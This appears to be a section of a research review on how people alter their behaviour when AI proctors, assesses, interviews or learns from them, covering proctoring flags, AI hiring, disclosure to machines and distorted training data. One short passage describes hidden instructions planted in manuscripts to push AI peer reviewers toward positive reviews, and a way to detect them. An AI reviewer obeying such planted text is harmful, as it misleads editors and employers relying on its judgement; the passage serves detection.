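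Proctoring software might deter cheating even if it detects little of it. Proctorio performed badly in a test by Bergmans and colleagues, but most of the students who tried it believed it would prevent cheating. The researchers liken it to a placebo. This deterrent could weaken as students learn what the software misses, and some students may treat it as a challenge.

However, OISE, the University of Toronto's education institute, describes four randomised field studies in which more than 700 university students cheated less without human supervision than with it. Students may have responded to being trusted. Scherrer and colleagues also report that reminders about academic integrity reduced cheating both with and without supervision.

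Chan and Ahn (2023) compared the in-person and unproctored online exam scores of nearly 2,000 students in 18 courses that moved online when the pandemic closed campuses in 2020. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.59, which they interpreted as evidence that cheating was either rare or ineffective. But Steger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 in five studies and concluded that students' rank order had changed considerably. Interpreting either figure requires knowing how closely the same students' scores on two proctored exams correlate. Even a perfect correlation would not rule out cheating, because the correlation would stay the same if cheating raised every score by ten points.

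None of these studies measures the effect of AI specifically. Several of those Scherrer and colleagues list used proctoring software, but none randomly assigned people to software or a human invigilator. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, a study of a Dutch economics programme, found no sign in the grades that students cheated more under online proctoring than in face-to-face exams. This gives some support for using online proctoring as a substitute, but a search for suspicious grades could miss cheating that was equally common in both settings.

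### Keeping still for the camera

Students who do not cheat may still change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 American students with disability accommodations about software and human proctors. One worried about looking at the scrap paper the examiners had provided. Another wondered whether closing her eyes to think would seem suspicious, and tried to "remain really still and look straight ahead", although ADHD made this difficult. Others narrated their movements in case someone was listening. The risk of being flagged also gives students who usually read questions aloud a reason to stay silent.

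Seven of the 16 students said it was harder to focus during the exam because they were anxious or busy controlling their movements. One student rushed to escape the monitoring, and another did so to leave the instructor less footage and fewer flags to review. A short exam time could therefore mean that the student knew the material, cheated or wanted to get away from the camera. These are students' own accounts, and the sample cannot show how common such behaviour is.

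If enough students suppress ordinary movements, the software's baseline for normal behaviour changes too. Suppose students usually look away 20 times in an exam but cut this to 8 when software is watching. A student who cannot suppress the movement still looks away 20 times and is now 12 above the average, without having done anything different. The footage would also mislead a developer who used it to learn how honest students behave, because it would show them trying not to look suspicious.

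Students may get used to proctoring, but the evidence is weak. Hutchinson and colleagues surveyed 127 people who had taken remotely proctored exams. Of these, 77 per cent thought the trade-off between privacy and exam integrity was sensible, compared with 41 per cent in a 2020 survey. But 72 per cent of the earlier participants were aged 18 to 24, compared with about 8 per cent of the later ones, so age may explain part of the difference. Even people who accept monitoring can sit unnaturally still while they are being watched.

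### How often the flags are right

To test Proctorio, Bergmans and colleagues gave 30 computer science students a mock exam. They asked six to cheat, five to act nervously and the other 19 to behave as usual. The software rated none of the cheaters as highly suspicious. Human reviewers, who did not know the students' roles, caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

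The reviewers watched a recording in full only if the software gave it a suspicion level above 30, and made just a spot check if the level was 20 or lower. Their reviews were therefore not independent of the software, because a low level also made it less likely that a person would notice anything.

The test included only six cheaters, so although the software detected none of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 46 per cent. The software wrongly flagged none of the 24 honest students, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The volunteers had unusual technical skills and nothing at stake. A Proctorio spokesperson referred Motherboard to three other studies with larger samples. The test used a 2020 version of one product, and later software may perform differently.

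More recently, *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) tested whether proctors correct the software's mistakes. The researchers work for Duolingo, which runs an online English test. They added fake AI flags for copied text to 170 real exam recordings that had already passed the security review. The proctors, who did not know about the experiment, rejected only 50 per cent of the fake flags.

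Duolingo then stopped counting irregular typing as supporting evidence. The AI had based its flags on typing, so irregular typing could not confirm them independently. The new guidelines also told proctors to reject a flag unless they saw suspicious behaviour on the video. In a second round with 170 different recordings, they rejected 71 per cent of the fake flags. They also rejected 13 per cent of real flags, up from 9 per cent, but nobody knows how many of those rejections were correct.

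Even a low error rate can affect many honest people. Suppose that 10,000 honest candidates and 100 who copy text take an exam. The software flags 80 of those who copy and 1 per cent of the honest candidates, which is about the rate Belzak and colleagues estimate for their software. If proctors uphold 90 per cent of the true flags and 29 per cent of the false ones, they will accuse 72 candidates who copied and 29 honest ones, so more than a quarter of the accusations will be wrong.

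Some groups may face more false accusations than others. In the first Duolingo round, proctors rejected 68 per cent of fake flags for American, Canadian and French candidates but only 18 per cent for Chinese candidates. The gap narrowed in the second round, when the rates were 87 and 71 per cent, though each group had 30 candidates or fewer. An earlier study of 357 students, cited by Hutchinson and colleagues, found that proctoring software flagged Black students and students with darker skin significantly more often.

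Anxiety can make a false flag look more convincing. Duolingo's revised guidelines still listed irregular eye movements and unusual body movements as supporting evidence, and a nervous but honest candidate may show both. Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed a student who used a screen magnifier and leaned towards the screen to see better. She was flagged so often that a live proctor ended her exam. When she retook it, a more lenient proctor flagged her less often.

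### What to check before using scores or flags

Anyone comparing scores from before and after a university introduced proctoring should check what else changed, such as the questions or the time limit, and count the students who dropped the course, abandoned the exam or had an exemption. One student whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed had opted out of video monitoring through the disability office. Three others lost exam time to technical faults, which can also affect scores.

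If marks fall mostly on questions that students could easily give to a chatbot, reduced cheating is a likely cause. If they fall by a similar amount on all questions, anxiety or a change in who took the exam is more likely. The analyst can then compare the results with the same students' supervised coursework, and check whether anxious students or those with disability accommodations lost more marks than others.

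Researchers using flags need to know whether each one records the software's alert, a reviewer's opinion or the result of a formal investigation. Akçapınar (2026), in *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, labelled 23 of 52 students "high-risk" from logged behaviour such as right-clicks, then trained a predictor on those labels. Such labels describe what students did on the computer but do not establish that they cheated.

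A change in the settings or software version can also alter the number of flags, even if students behave the same. Reviewers can estimate how much cheating the software misses by watching a random sample of complete recordings without seeing the flags, though they will miss some cheating themselves. Fake flags like Duolingo's can show how often reviewers accept a false alarm, provided someone removes them before they affect a student's result.

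## Applicants and interviewees assessed by AI

Job applicants often have to guess what an assessor wants. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them stressed their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion, compared with people who expected a human assessor.

Because all twelve studies measured how people described themselves and none measured whether they reasoned more analytically, the results are evidence only about self-presentation.

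### More analytical for an AI

One of the experiments included a group that expected no assessment, so the effect specific to AI can be separated from the effect of being assessed at all. Participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who expected no assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor 5.60, and those who expected an AI 5.85. Expecting an AI assessor therefore raised the average by 0.43 points. Expecting a human raised it by 0.18, which leaves an AI-specific effect of 0.25.

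These were self-reports with nothing at stake. Goergen and colleagues then gave people a reason to care about their answers by offering places in a research pool. Applicants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The researchers added up the positions of the four analytical traits, so scores ranged from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom), with 18 for an even mixture. They ran this task in four experiments, three of which included a third group.

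| Participants | Median score, human assessor | Median score, AI assessor | Median score, third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 18 | 16 | None |
| 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 (AI assessor, after considering that their expectations might be wrong) |
| 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 (AI assessor, after writing why it might focus on emotion and intuition) |
| 2,330 | 20 | 18 | 19 (AI first, with a human making the final decision) |

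This is measured behaviour, since applicants believed the ranking would determine whether they got in. But the differences are small, with the medians moving by one or two places in total across four traits. In the last three experiments, people facing an AI presented themselves as roughly equally analytical and intuitive, while people facing a human leaned towards intuition.

The last row resembles what many employers tell applicants. The promise of a final human decision roughly halved the difference in medians.

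### Whether a belief about AI causes the shift

Goergen and colleagues propose that people think AI values analysis over intuition and emphasise whatever they expect it to reward. In an experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how much they thought their assessor prioritised analytical qualities, averaging 5.79 out of 7 for an AI and 4.19 for a human. In a statistical analysis, this belief accounted for 0.30 of the 0.41-point difference between AI and human assessment in how analytically people said they would approach a task. The analysis cannot show that the belief caused the difference, because people who had just described themselves as analytical might have justified it by saying that the AI wanted them to be.

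The better test is to change the belief and see whether the self-descriptions change too. In one experiment, some participants wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before they ranked their traits. Their median returned to 20, the same as for a human assessor. In another, participants read that it was a mistake to think an algorithm could not process emotions, and wrote down a reason why it might focus on emotions. Their median rose to 21, so they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human.

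Changing the belief therefore seems to remove the effect, and a strong enough hint can reverse it. However, many people quit when they reached the writing task. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups. If analytical people were more likely to quit, those who stayed would have looked more intuitive anyway. The instruction also closed the whole gap in the rankings, even though in a separate trial it closed only about half of the gap in beliefs about AI and human assessors. Some participants may have taken the instruction as advice on how to answer.

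People who knew more about AI were not clearly less affected. In a sample of 1,166 Americans chosen to match the population, the researchers tested whether the effect depended on AI literacy, use of AI, attitudes to it, personality and several other characteristics. Only age made a significant difference, with a larger effect among younger people, and this could be chance given how many characteristics they tested. The usual background questions therefore give analysts little help in adjusting for the effect.

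### Real applicants and the 27 per cent

Goergen and colleagues also tested this on Upwork, a website for freelancers. They posted two job ads for an event planner, identical except that one said an AI would assess applications and the other said a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Across the 278 usable applications, the average rating was 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed job, a standardised difference of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.49).

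This result is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. The researchers alternated batches of invitations between the two jobs but could not guarantee random assignment. They invited 1,861 freelancers, who could all see who would assess them before deciding whether to apply, and fewer than one in five did. Analytical people may have been keener to apply when the assessor was an AI, so the result could reflect who applied rather than a change in behaviour. The researchers also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which encouraged them to say what they thought would work.

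A survey covered 1,421 real candidates who had taken a recruitment test made by the company Equalture. Nobody had told them who or what assessed them. The more they suspected an algorithm, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12. It could also arise because people who try hard to impress spend more time wondering how the scoring works.

In the experiment that included the unassessed group, participants answered the same five questions about analytical thinking twice, at least four days apart. About 390 of them expected an AI assessor on one occasion and a human on the other. Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer who wanted an average score above 6 out of 7. Under this rule, 27 per cent of participants would pass with an AI assessor and fail with a human one. This figure presumably rests on those 390 people, because the comparison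 needs both scores from the same person.

No employer selected anybody, and the researchers chose the cutoff, though they report similar patterns with other cutoffs. The figure also counts changes in only one direction. Suppose 27 of 100 people pass only with the AI and 12 pass only with the human. Then 15 more people pass with the AI than with the human, but the result differs for 39. Some of those 39 would have got different results even with the same assessor twice, because people rarely answer a questionnaire identically four days apart. The experiment included people who faced the same kind of assessor both times, and comparing their two results could show how many people cross the cutoff by chance.

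A cutoff score also makes a general rise in scores look more important than it would be in many real competitions. If an employer hires the ten highest scorers and every applicant raises their score by half a point because an AI is assessing them, the same ten people get the jobs. The employer hires different people only if some applicants adjust more than others.

### Exaggeration and text meant only for machines

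In one-way video interviews, where applicants record answers to set questions without a live interviewer, some people go beyond stressing real traits and exaggerate. *From Opacity to Transparency* examined this among hundreds of online job seekers. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, applicants admitted to considerably more embellishment when they knew an AI would evaluate their videos than when they expected a human. An analysis of the recordings agreed with what they admitted, so the evidence does not depend on self-report alone.

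The AI tool scored applicants who stretched the truth as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down. The AI's scores therefore contained a label error that the human scores partly avoided. Anyone using the AI's scores to measure qualifications would also be measuring willingness to exaggerate.

The researchers told another group that the AI would look at facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate qualities such as teamwork and work style. This group behaved as authentically as the applicants who expected a human. As in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues, people changed their behaviour less when they had less to guess about how they would be assessed. *Better Together* (2025) cites surveys suggesting that most applicants admit to claiming in-demand skills they lack,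 so matching the human group does not necessarily mean telling the truth.

Applicants also describe such tactics outside experiments. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) draws on interviews with applicants and Reddit comments about recorded AI interviews. Nine interviewees and 41 Reddit users described deliberately using certain keywords. Others had a language model write their answers, and some had an AI voice deliver them, so the recording contained none of the applicant's own behaviour. People who post about beating a system are not typical applicants, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common the tactics are.

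Work by Suen and Hung, including *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces on job candidates*, suggests that AI can increase or decrease faking in interviews, depending on the interface and how human interviewers are involved. A result from one product may therefore not hold for another.

Some people hide instructions to AI reviewers in the documents they submit. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes 18 research manuscripts containing such instructions, most of which were to give a positive review. An applicant could do the same in a CV. Anyone building a dataset from submitted documents can look for hidden instructions by comparing the text software extracts from each file with the text visible on the page.

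### Who applies when an AI will assess them

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran two field experiments on recruitment in the technology sector, where most workers are men. Women were less likely than men to complete their applications, but the gap was smaller when AI assessed the applicants. The experiments measured completion rates directly, but the suggested explanation, that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators, is based on survey answers.

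In a later experiment with contrary results, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to recorded audio or video interviews, live online interviews or a control group. *Better Together* describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that requiring a recorded interview with AI evaluation cut the share of applicants who continued their application by about 53 per cent. If 60 of 100 applicants would otherwise have continued, about 28 would do so under this requirement. The drop was largest among women and the best-qualified applicants.

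The two results may be compatible. Women may prefer an AI to a human evaluator and still dislike recording answers for nobody in particular. The 53 per cent figure seems to combine reactions to the recorded format and to the AI, so it does not measure the effect of the AI alone.

If the best-qualified applicants drop out when an employer introduces AI interviews, average scores fall even if the AI makes nobody nervous. The employer could check for this by comparing applicants who dropped out with those who stayed, using information from before they learned about the AI, such as qualifications or earlier test scores.

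### Greater candour with a machine

People may be more open with a machine because it cannot think less of them. In an older meta-analysis, Weisband and Kiesler found that people disclosed more on computer forms than with traditional methods, especially about things that were illegal, unethical or stigmatised. A form cannot hold a conversation, so that result may not apply to an AI that asks questions aloud.

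In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 people through Craigslist ads for a health-screening interview with a talking animated character on a screen. The character asked, for example, how easily they got a good night's sleep. The researchers told some participants that a computer program controlled the character, and others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. The researchers decided separately whether a program or a person was really in control, so what they told participants could be untrue.

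Participants who believed a program controlled the character scored lower on a questionnaire about fear of being judged than those who believed a colleague controlled it (16.5 against 18.6). They also scored slightly lower on a measure of trying to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Who actually controlled the character had no detectable effect on either score.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Gratch and colleagues give a standardised difference of 0.75 for fear of judgement, but their averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. They excluded participants who did not believe what they had been told and some sessions that went wrong. This left fewer than 150 people and may have made the groups less alike. They also relied on questionnaires completed after the interview and did not count what people disclosed. The University of Southern California nevertheless reported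 that people in a companion paper led by Lucas "were more honest about their symptoms". Feeling less judged is a reason to expect more honesty, but it does not show that people were more honest.

The human observers in this experiment were also unseen strangers, listening from next door. "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there," one participant said. Patients may be much more guarded with an unseen stranger than with a familiar doctor, so the experiment could overstate how much more candid they would be with an AI than in ordinary care. This added candour may also fade. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which people gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves to an animated character over time, while those using a text-based system did so less and less.

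### Job interviews conducted by AI

The largest experiment on AI interviewers, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), took place in the Philippines. A recruitment company randomly assigned about 67,000 applications for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Applicants therefore had less reason to tailor their answers to an AI than participants in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues did.

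Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 per cent received job offers, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a human. The AI interviews also covered more topics, 6.8 on average against 5.5. This doesn't show that applicants were more open with the AI, because a topic counted only if the interviewer asked about it. Human recruiters ended about 25 per cent of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet some requirement, while only about 7 per cent of AI interviews ended that way. Ending an interview early left less time for topics such as career goals.

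With the AI, applicants also asked fewer questions and made fewer short remarks to show that they were listening. The study had no independent record of their work history or motives, so it cannot show whether their answers were more truthful. In a follow-up survey, the two groups reported almost the same levels of comfort and stress, but people found the AI conversation less natural. Only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and they may have been more contented than those who did not.

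In a version revised in September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to interviews that were more consistent across applicants but still adapted to each one. They also report that the AI-interviewed workers were no less productive once hired, which gives some reassurance that the extra offers did not go to people who had oversold themselves. Still, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent AI conversation can reward a style of speaking unrelated to the job.

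When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. They had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a human, so comparing the two groups' transcripts would not isolate the effect of the AI. These were actual choices rather than stated preferences, but the procedure may have encouraged them, because the AI phoned anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked them to decide. In the group assigned to the AI, 5 per cent of interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI.

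### Replacing a listener or adding one

Evidence that people feel freer with a virtual interviewer is compatible with patients' fears about speaking openly to a doctor while software records them. An AI that conducts an interview alone can remove the human listener, whereas an ambient scribe leaves the doctor in the room and adds a record that others may read.

In the earlier invented example, 80 of 100 heavy drinkers would tell their doctor in private how much they drink, and 60 would do so with an ambient scribe running. If 90 would tell a virtual interviewer when they believed nobody was listening, replacing the doctor with the interviewer would add 10 disclosures, whereas adding the scribe removes 20. A clinic that bought a scribe because of research on virtual interviewers would expect disclosures to rise, but they would fall.

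Gratch and colleagues distinguish between having another person in the room and believing that someone is judging one's answers at that moment. Survey researchers have reduced the worry about immediate judgment by having people write their answers on paper and seal them in an envelope in front of the interviewer. People answered more honestly, even though they knew that somebody would eventually read the answers. An AI interviewer may work in a similar way, even if a doctor or recruiter sees the transcript later. A scribe doesn't have this advantage because the doctor hears everything as the patient says it.

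People's answers also depend on what they stand to gain. Job applicants could benefit from appearing analytical or highly qualified, while participants in the health interviews had little to gain from it. The same person could tell a virtual nurse about a drinking problem but exaggerate their sales record to an AI recruiter.

Anyone collecting interviews of this kind should therefore ask participants afterwards who they thought was listening, who they thought would read or hear the answers later, and who or what they thought would score them. Otherwise, an analyst could pool two sets of AI-led interviews that look identical, although one group believed they were alone with a machine and the other thought a stranger was listening next door.

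## What altered behaviour does to training data

When developers train a model on recorded consultations, interviews or office work, the model also learns from people's reactions to being recorded. Often people are reacting to a doctor, employer or examiner who might see the record. If they know the record will be used to train a model, they may react to that too.

### People who know they are training a model

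*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested whether people choose differently when an AI will learn from their choices. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject very unequal ones.

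Participants played the responder. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI that makes offers, and told others nothing about training. Across five experiments, people who believed they were training the AI rejected unfair splits more often, giving up money to try to make it offer fairer ones. They did this whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. The experiments measured actual behaviour, and each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an article from the researchers' university.

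*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind in enough detail to estimate the size of the effect. Participants received 24 offers for splitting $10, half labelled as coming from an AI and half from another participant. Offers of $1 to $3 counted as unfair. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid 5 per cent of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting an unfair offer could cost at most 15 cents.

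The table compares people who were training an AI with a control group that heard nothing about training. The standardised differences and approximate intervals were calculated from the paper's test statistics and group sizes.

| What participants believed | Training group and control group | Fall in acceptance of unfair offers (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would later meet the AI they trained (first experiment) | 110 and 103 | 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.63 |
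| They would later meet the AI they trained (second experiment) | 127 and 101 | 0.62 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Only other people would meet the AI they trained (second experiment) | 107 and 101 | 0.69 | 0.41 to 0.97 |

People who would never meet the AI rejected about as many unfair offers as those who would, so personal gain is unlikely to be the main reason. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people may still have hoped other participants would do the same for them. The effect might also shrink if rejecting an unfair offer cost more than a few cents.

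In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from the offer. The control group saw neither, so some of the difference could come from feeling watched. The experiments also didn't include people who thought a human would learn from their choices. Such people might reject unfair offers too, as a parent might when playing in front of a child. The results therefore measure the total effect of knowing about the training, and the AI-specific effect is unknown.

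*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make later. Those who would make the offers themselves could have earned the most by accepting low offers, because they would have collected the money and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. Participants rejected unfair offers instead. The researchers concluded that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. But people can decide after careful thought that fairness matters more than a few cents, so their choices alone do not show how much they deliberated.

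Many people may not react to a notice about training because they do not read it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let some participants choose whether to allow training and whether to read how the AI would use their data. Most allowed it, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In another experiment, participants spent about as long reading a detailed explanation as a brief one, and changed their behaviour about as much.

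A consent log would list both participants who read the explanation and those who didn't as informed, although their choices differed. To tell them apart, developers would need to record who opened the explanation as well as who ticked the box. Even then, reading might not account for the whole difference, because people who care more about fairness may also be more likely to read such notices.

The change in behaviour can outlast the training. In their 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again and told them that this time no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had previously trained an AI still behaved differently. The researchers interpret this as a habit, though the participants may also have wanted to be consistent. A developer therefore cannot get an unobserved baseline just by turning the training off and recording the same people again. It would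 be safer to use people who have never trained the model, or records from before the participants started training it.

A modest change in people's choices can alter what a model learns to do. Suppose a developer trains an AI to keep as much of the $10 as possible, and people ordinarily accept 85 per cent of $3 offers and 95 per cent of $4 offers. The AI keeps an average of $5.95 if it offers $3 (85 per cent of $7) and $5.70 if it offers $4 (95 per cent of $6), so $3 is the better offer. If people who know about the training accept only 70 per cent of $3 offers, the average for $3 falls to $4.90, and the AI learns to offer $4.

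Those people would have got what they wanted. A developer who wants an AI to treat people the way they think it should may prefer such data to a record of ordinary behaviour. But an economist who used the same data to predict how people respond to a $3 offer would be off by 15 percentage points.

People can also teach a model to behave badly. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. As Treiman and colleagues recount, users deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours.

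### Recording staff to train AI agents

Employers have begun to collect training data from their own staff. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes (Reuters, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). The software also took some screenshots (Roytburg, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). Meta wanted the data to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It said its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026).

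The news reports contain no measurements of whether employees worked differently while the software was running, but employees had reasons to. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews, which gave staff who believed this less reason to look busy for the software. But Meta was also planning to lay off 10 per cent of its workforce, and an employee who expected an agent to take over a task had little reason to demonstrate the task well.

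After weeks of protest, including a petition with more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. This gave employees some privacy but also let them choose which work the model would learn from. If someone spends 80 minutes of an eight-hour day fixing mistakes and pauses the recording for 60 of those minutes, fixing mistakes takes up 17 per cent of the day but only 5 per cent of the recording. An agent trained on that recording would have few examples of how to recover from an error, even if the employee worked as usual.

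Meta paused the programme in June after a lapse left sensitive data exposed, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). In September, Business Standard reported that the company had suspended it after the protests and an internal leak (*Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

A developer using recordings like these should ask when employees could pause them and how often they did. A log of pauses would help, though it would not show what people did during them. Comparing records of finished work, such as resolved support requests, from before and after the recording began could show whether people changed their pace or choice of tasks.

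### What a model learns from withheld facts

People in a dataset may have kept something from a doctor or employer, and the model then learns from a record that omits it. Most of them are not trying to teach the model anything. The table shows two invented groups of patients who drink heavily at the same rate but differ in how often they tell their doctor.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
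| Heavy drinkers | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Heavy drinkers who tell the doctor | 75% | 45% |
| Patients recorded as heavy drinkers | 150 (15%) | 90 (9%) |
| Heavy drinkers among the remaining patients | 50 of 850 (5.9%) | 110 of 910 (12.1%) |

A model fitted to these records would estimate the risk of heavy drinking at 15 per cent in group A and 9 per cent in group B, although the groups drink equally. A clinic that divided 120 counselling places in proportion to these estimates would give 75 to group A and 45 to group B, when each should get 60.

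Developers usually test a model on held-out records, which they set aside before training. This test would not reveal the error, because the patients' silence affects the held-out records too. Those records would also show rates of about 15 and 9 per cent, so the model would seem accurate for both groups. Collecting more records, even from 100,000 patients in each group, would make the estimates more precise without reducing this error.

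Withholding information can even reverse a correlation in the data if the people most at risk have the most to lose by speaking. Suppose 25 per cent of lorry drivers drink heavily, compared with 15 per cent of other patients. The drivers fear losing their licences, so only 40 per cent of the heavy drinkers among them tell the doctor, compared with 80 per cent of the heavy drinkers among other patients. The records would show heavy drinking in 10 per cent of drivers and 12 per cent of other patients. A model trained on these records would associate lorry driving with less heavy drinking.

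Nobody has measured how much withholding from AI scribes differs between groups. The NYU Langone survey recorded only stated intentions, so it cannot supply real values for the 75 and 45 per cent. A developer could check for the problem by giving a random sample of patients from each group a test that does not depend on what they say, such as a blood test for heavy drinking. If the test results showed similar rates in both groups but the records showed different rates, the records would be a poor source of labels.

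Staff can distort the labels too. De Masi and colleagues worry that clinicians who know they are on camera may avoid unconventional but appropriate decisions, or favour actions that are easy to document. Models trained on the recordings would then "encode performance rather than practice", though the researchers did not train a model to test this. They also note that one recording of a medical emergency may be used for documentation, staff debriefing, quality review and algorithm development. A doctor who acts cautiously because a manager may review the case therefore also changes the training data, even without knowing that the recording may be used to develop an algorithm.

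### When the AI is also present in use

Altered behaviour doesn't matter for predicting what the records will contain if the same AI will be listening when the clinic uses the model, because patients will withhold the same things then. If the clinic wants to know how many notes will mention heavy drinking next year, 150 and 90 are good forecasts.

The forecasts are good only while people keep withholding information at the same rate. If group B gets used to the scribe and the share of its heavy drinkers who tell the doctor rises to 60 per cent, the recorded rate will rise from 9 to 12 per cent. An analyst could mistake this for a one-third increase in heavy drinking.

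Having the AI present during both training and use makes the model's predictions match the records, but it does not bring either closer to how much people actually drink. Suppose one in ten heavy drinkers in each group later develops liver disease. Each group will have 20 cases, but a clinic that relied on the model would prepare for 15 in group A and 9 in group B.

The reply is much stronger if people's altered behaviour affects only the model's input. If the developer takes the labels from blood tests and uses the conversation only as input, the model can learn how common heavy drinking is among the patients in each group who do not mention it. It would correctly estimate their risk at 5.9 per cent in group A and 12.1 per cent in group B, so it would no longer rank group B as safer. Withholding would still make the model less useful, because it could not identify the 110 heavy drinkers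 among the 910 patients in group B who did not mention heavy drinking.

In this case, having the AI present during both training and use helps. In the invented clinic described earlier, 80 per cent of heavy drinkers disclosed their drinking in private and 60 per cent did so with a scribe running. If 20 per cent of all patients drink heavily, 4.8 per cent of those who say nothing in private are heavy drinkers, compared with 9.1 per cent of those who say nothing in front of the scribe. A model trained on private consultations would underestimate the chance that a silent patient drinks heavily by almost half when doctors used it with a scribe.

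### Retraining on people's reactions

A model can also influence the data that developers later use to retrain it. Suppose the model rates group B as low-risk, so doctors start asking about alcohol at only two-thirds of that group's visits. If nobody raises the subject unprompted, the recorded rate falls from 9 to 6 per cent. A model retrained on the new records would rate the group as even lower-risk, although nobody had changed how much they drank.

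People may also respond to the model directly. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes one form of this as a game. A decision-maker publishes a rule for sorting people, and each person can then spend money or effort to change how they appear. People do so if a better result is worth more to them than what they spend. Strategic classification is the problem of choosing a rule that still sorts people correctly after they have responded.

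For example, an employer might want applicants whose true score is at least 60 out of 100. If everyone is willing to exaggerate by up to 10 points to pass, a pass mark of 60 will let in applicants with a true score of 50. The employer can fix this by raising the mark to 70, which only applicants with a true score of 60 or more can reach. But this works only if everyone exaggerates. An honest applicant with a true score of 65 would now fail, while someone with a true score of 60 who added 10 points would pass.

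The theory usually assumes that people respond rationally and for their own benefit. Treiman and colleagues point out that people often don't. Some participants gave up money to make an AI fairer for strangers, a choice that would be hard to predict from their financial interests alone.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a more general theory in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict, for any reason, such as people gaming the model, teaching it or avoiding it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that arise while it is in use, so retraining on those data doesn't change it.

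Suppose applicants would average 10 points on a questionnaire if no software were scoring them. The company publishes the software's estimate of the average, and applicants try to keep up with it, so that each new group averages 10 plus 0.3 times the last estimate. The company then retrains the software on that group. If *m* is the estimate, the rule is:

new *m* = 10 + 0.3 × last *m*

The first estimate, from applicants who had no estimate to react to, is 10. The next group averages 10 + 3 = 13, and the group after that averages 10 + 3.9 = 13.9. The estimates settle where each new one equals the last, so *m* = 10 + 0.3*m*, which gives *m* = 10 / 0.7, or about 14.3.

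The software's prediction error shrinks each round, even as its estimate moves further from the baseline of 10. The first estimate is 3 points below the next group's average, the second is 0.9 below and the third is 0.27 below. At 14.3, the estimate is accurate about how applicants present themselves to the software but 4.3 points too high for how they would describe themselves otherwise. A company that monitored only the prediction error would think the software was improving and see no reason to investigate.

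Repeated retraining does not always converge. If applicants added a full point for each point in the last estimate, the averages would run 10, 20, 30 and so on until they reached the top of the scale. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape. Even then, the model's estimate may still differ from the unobserved baseline.

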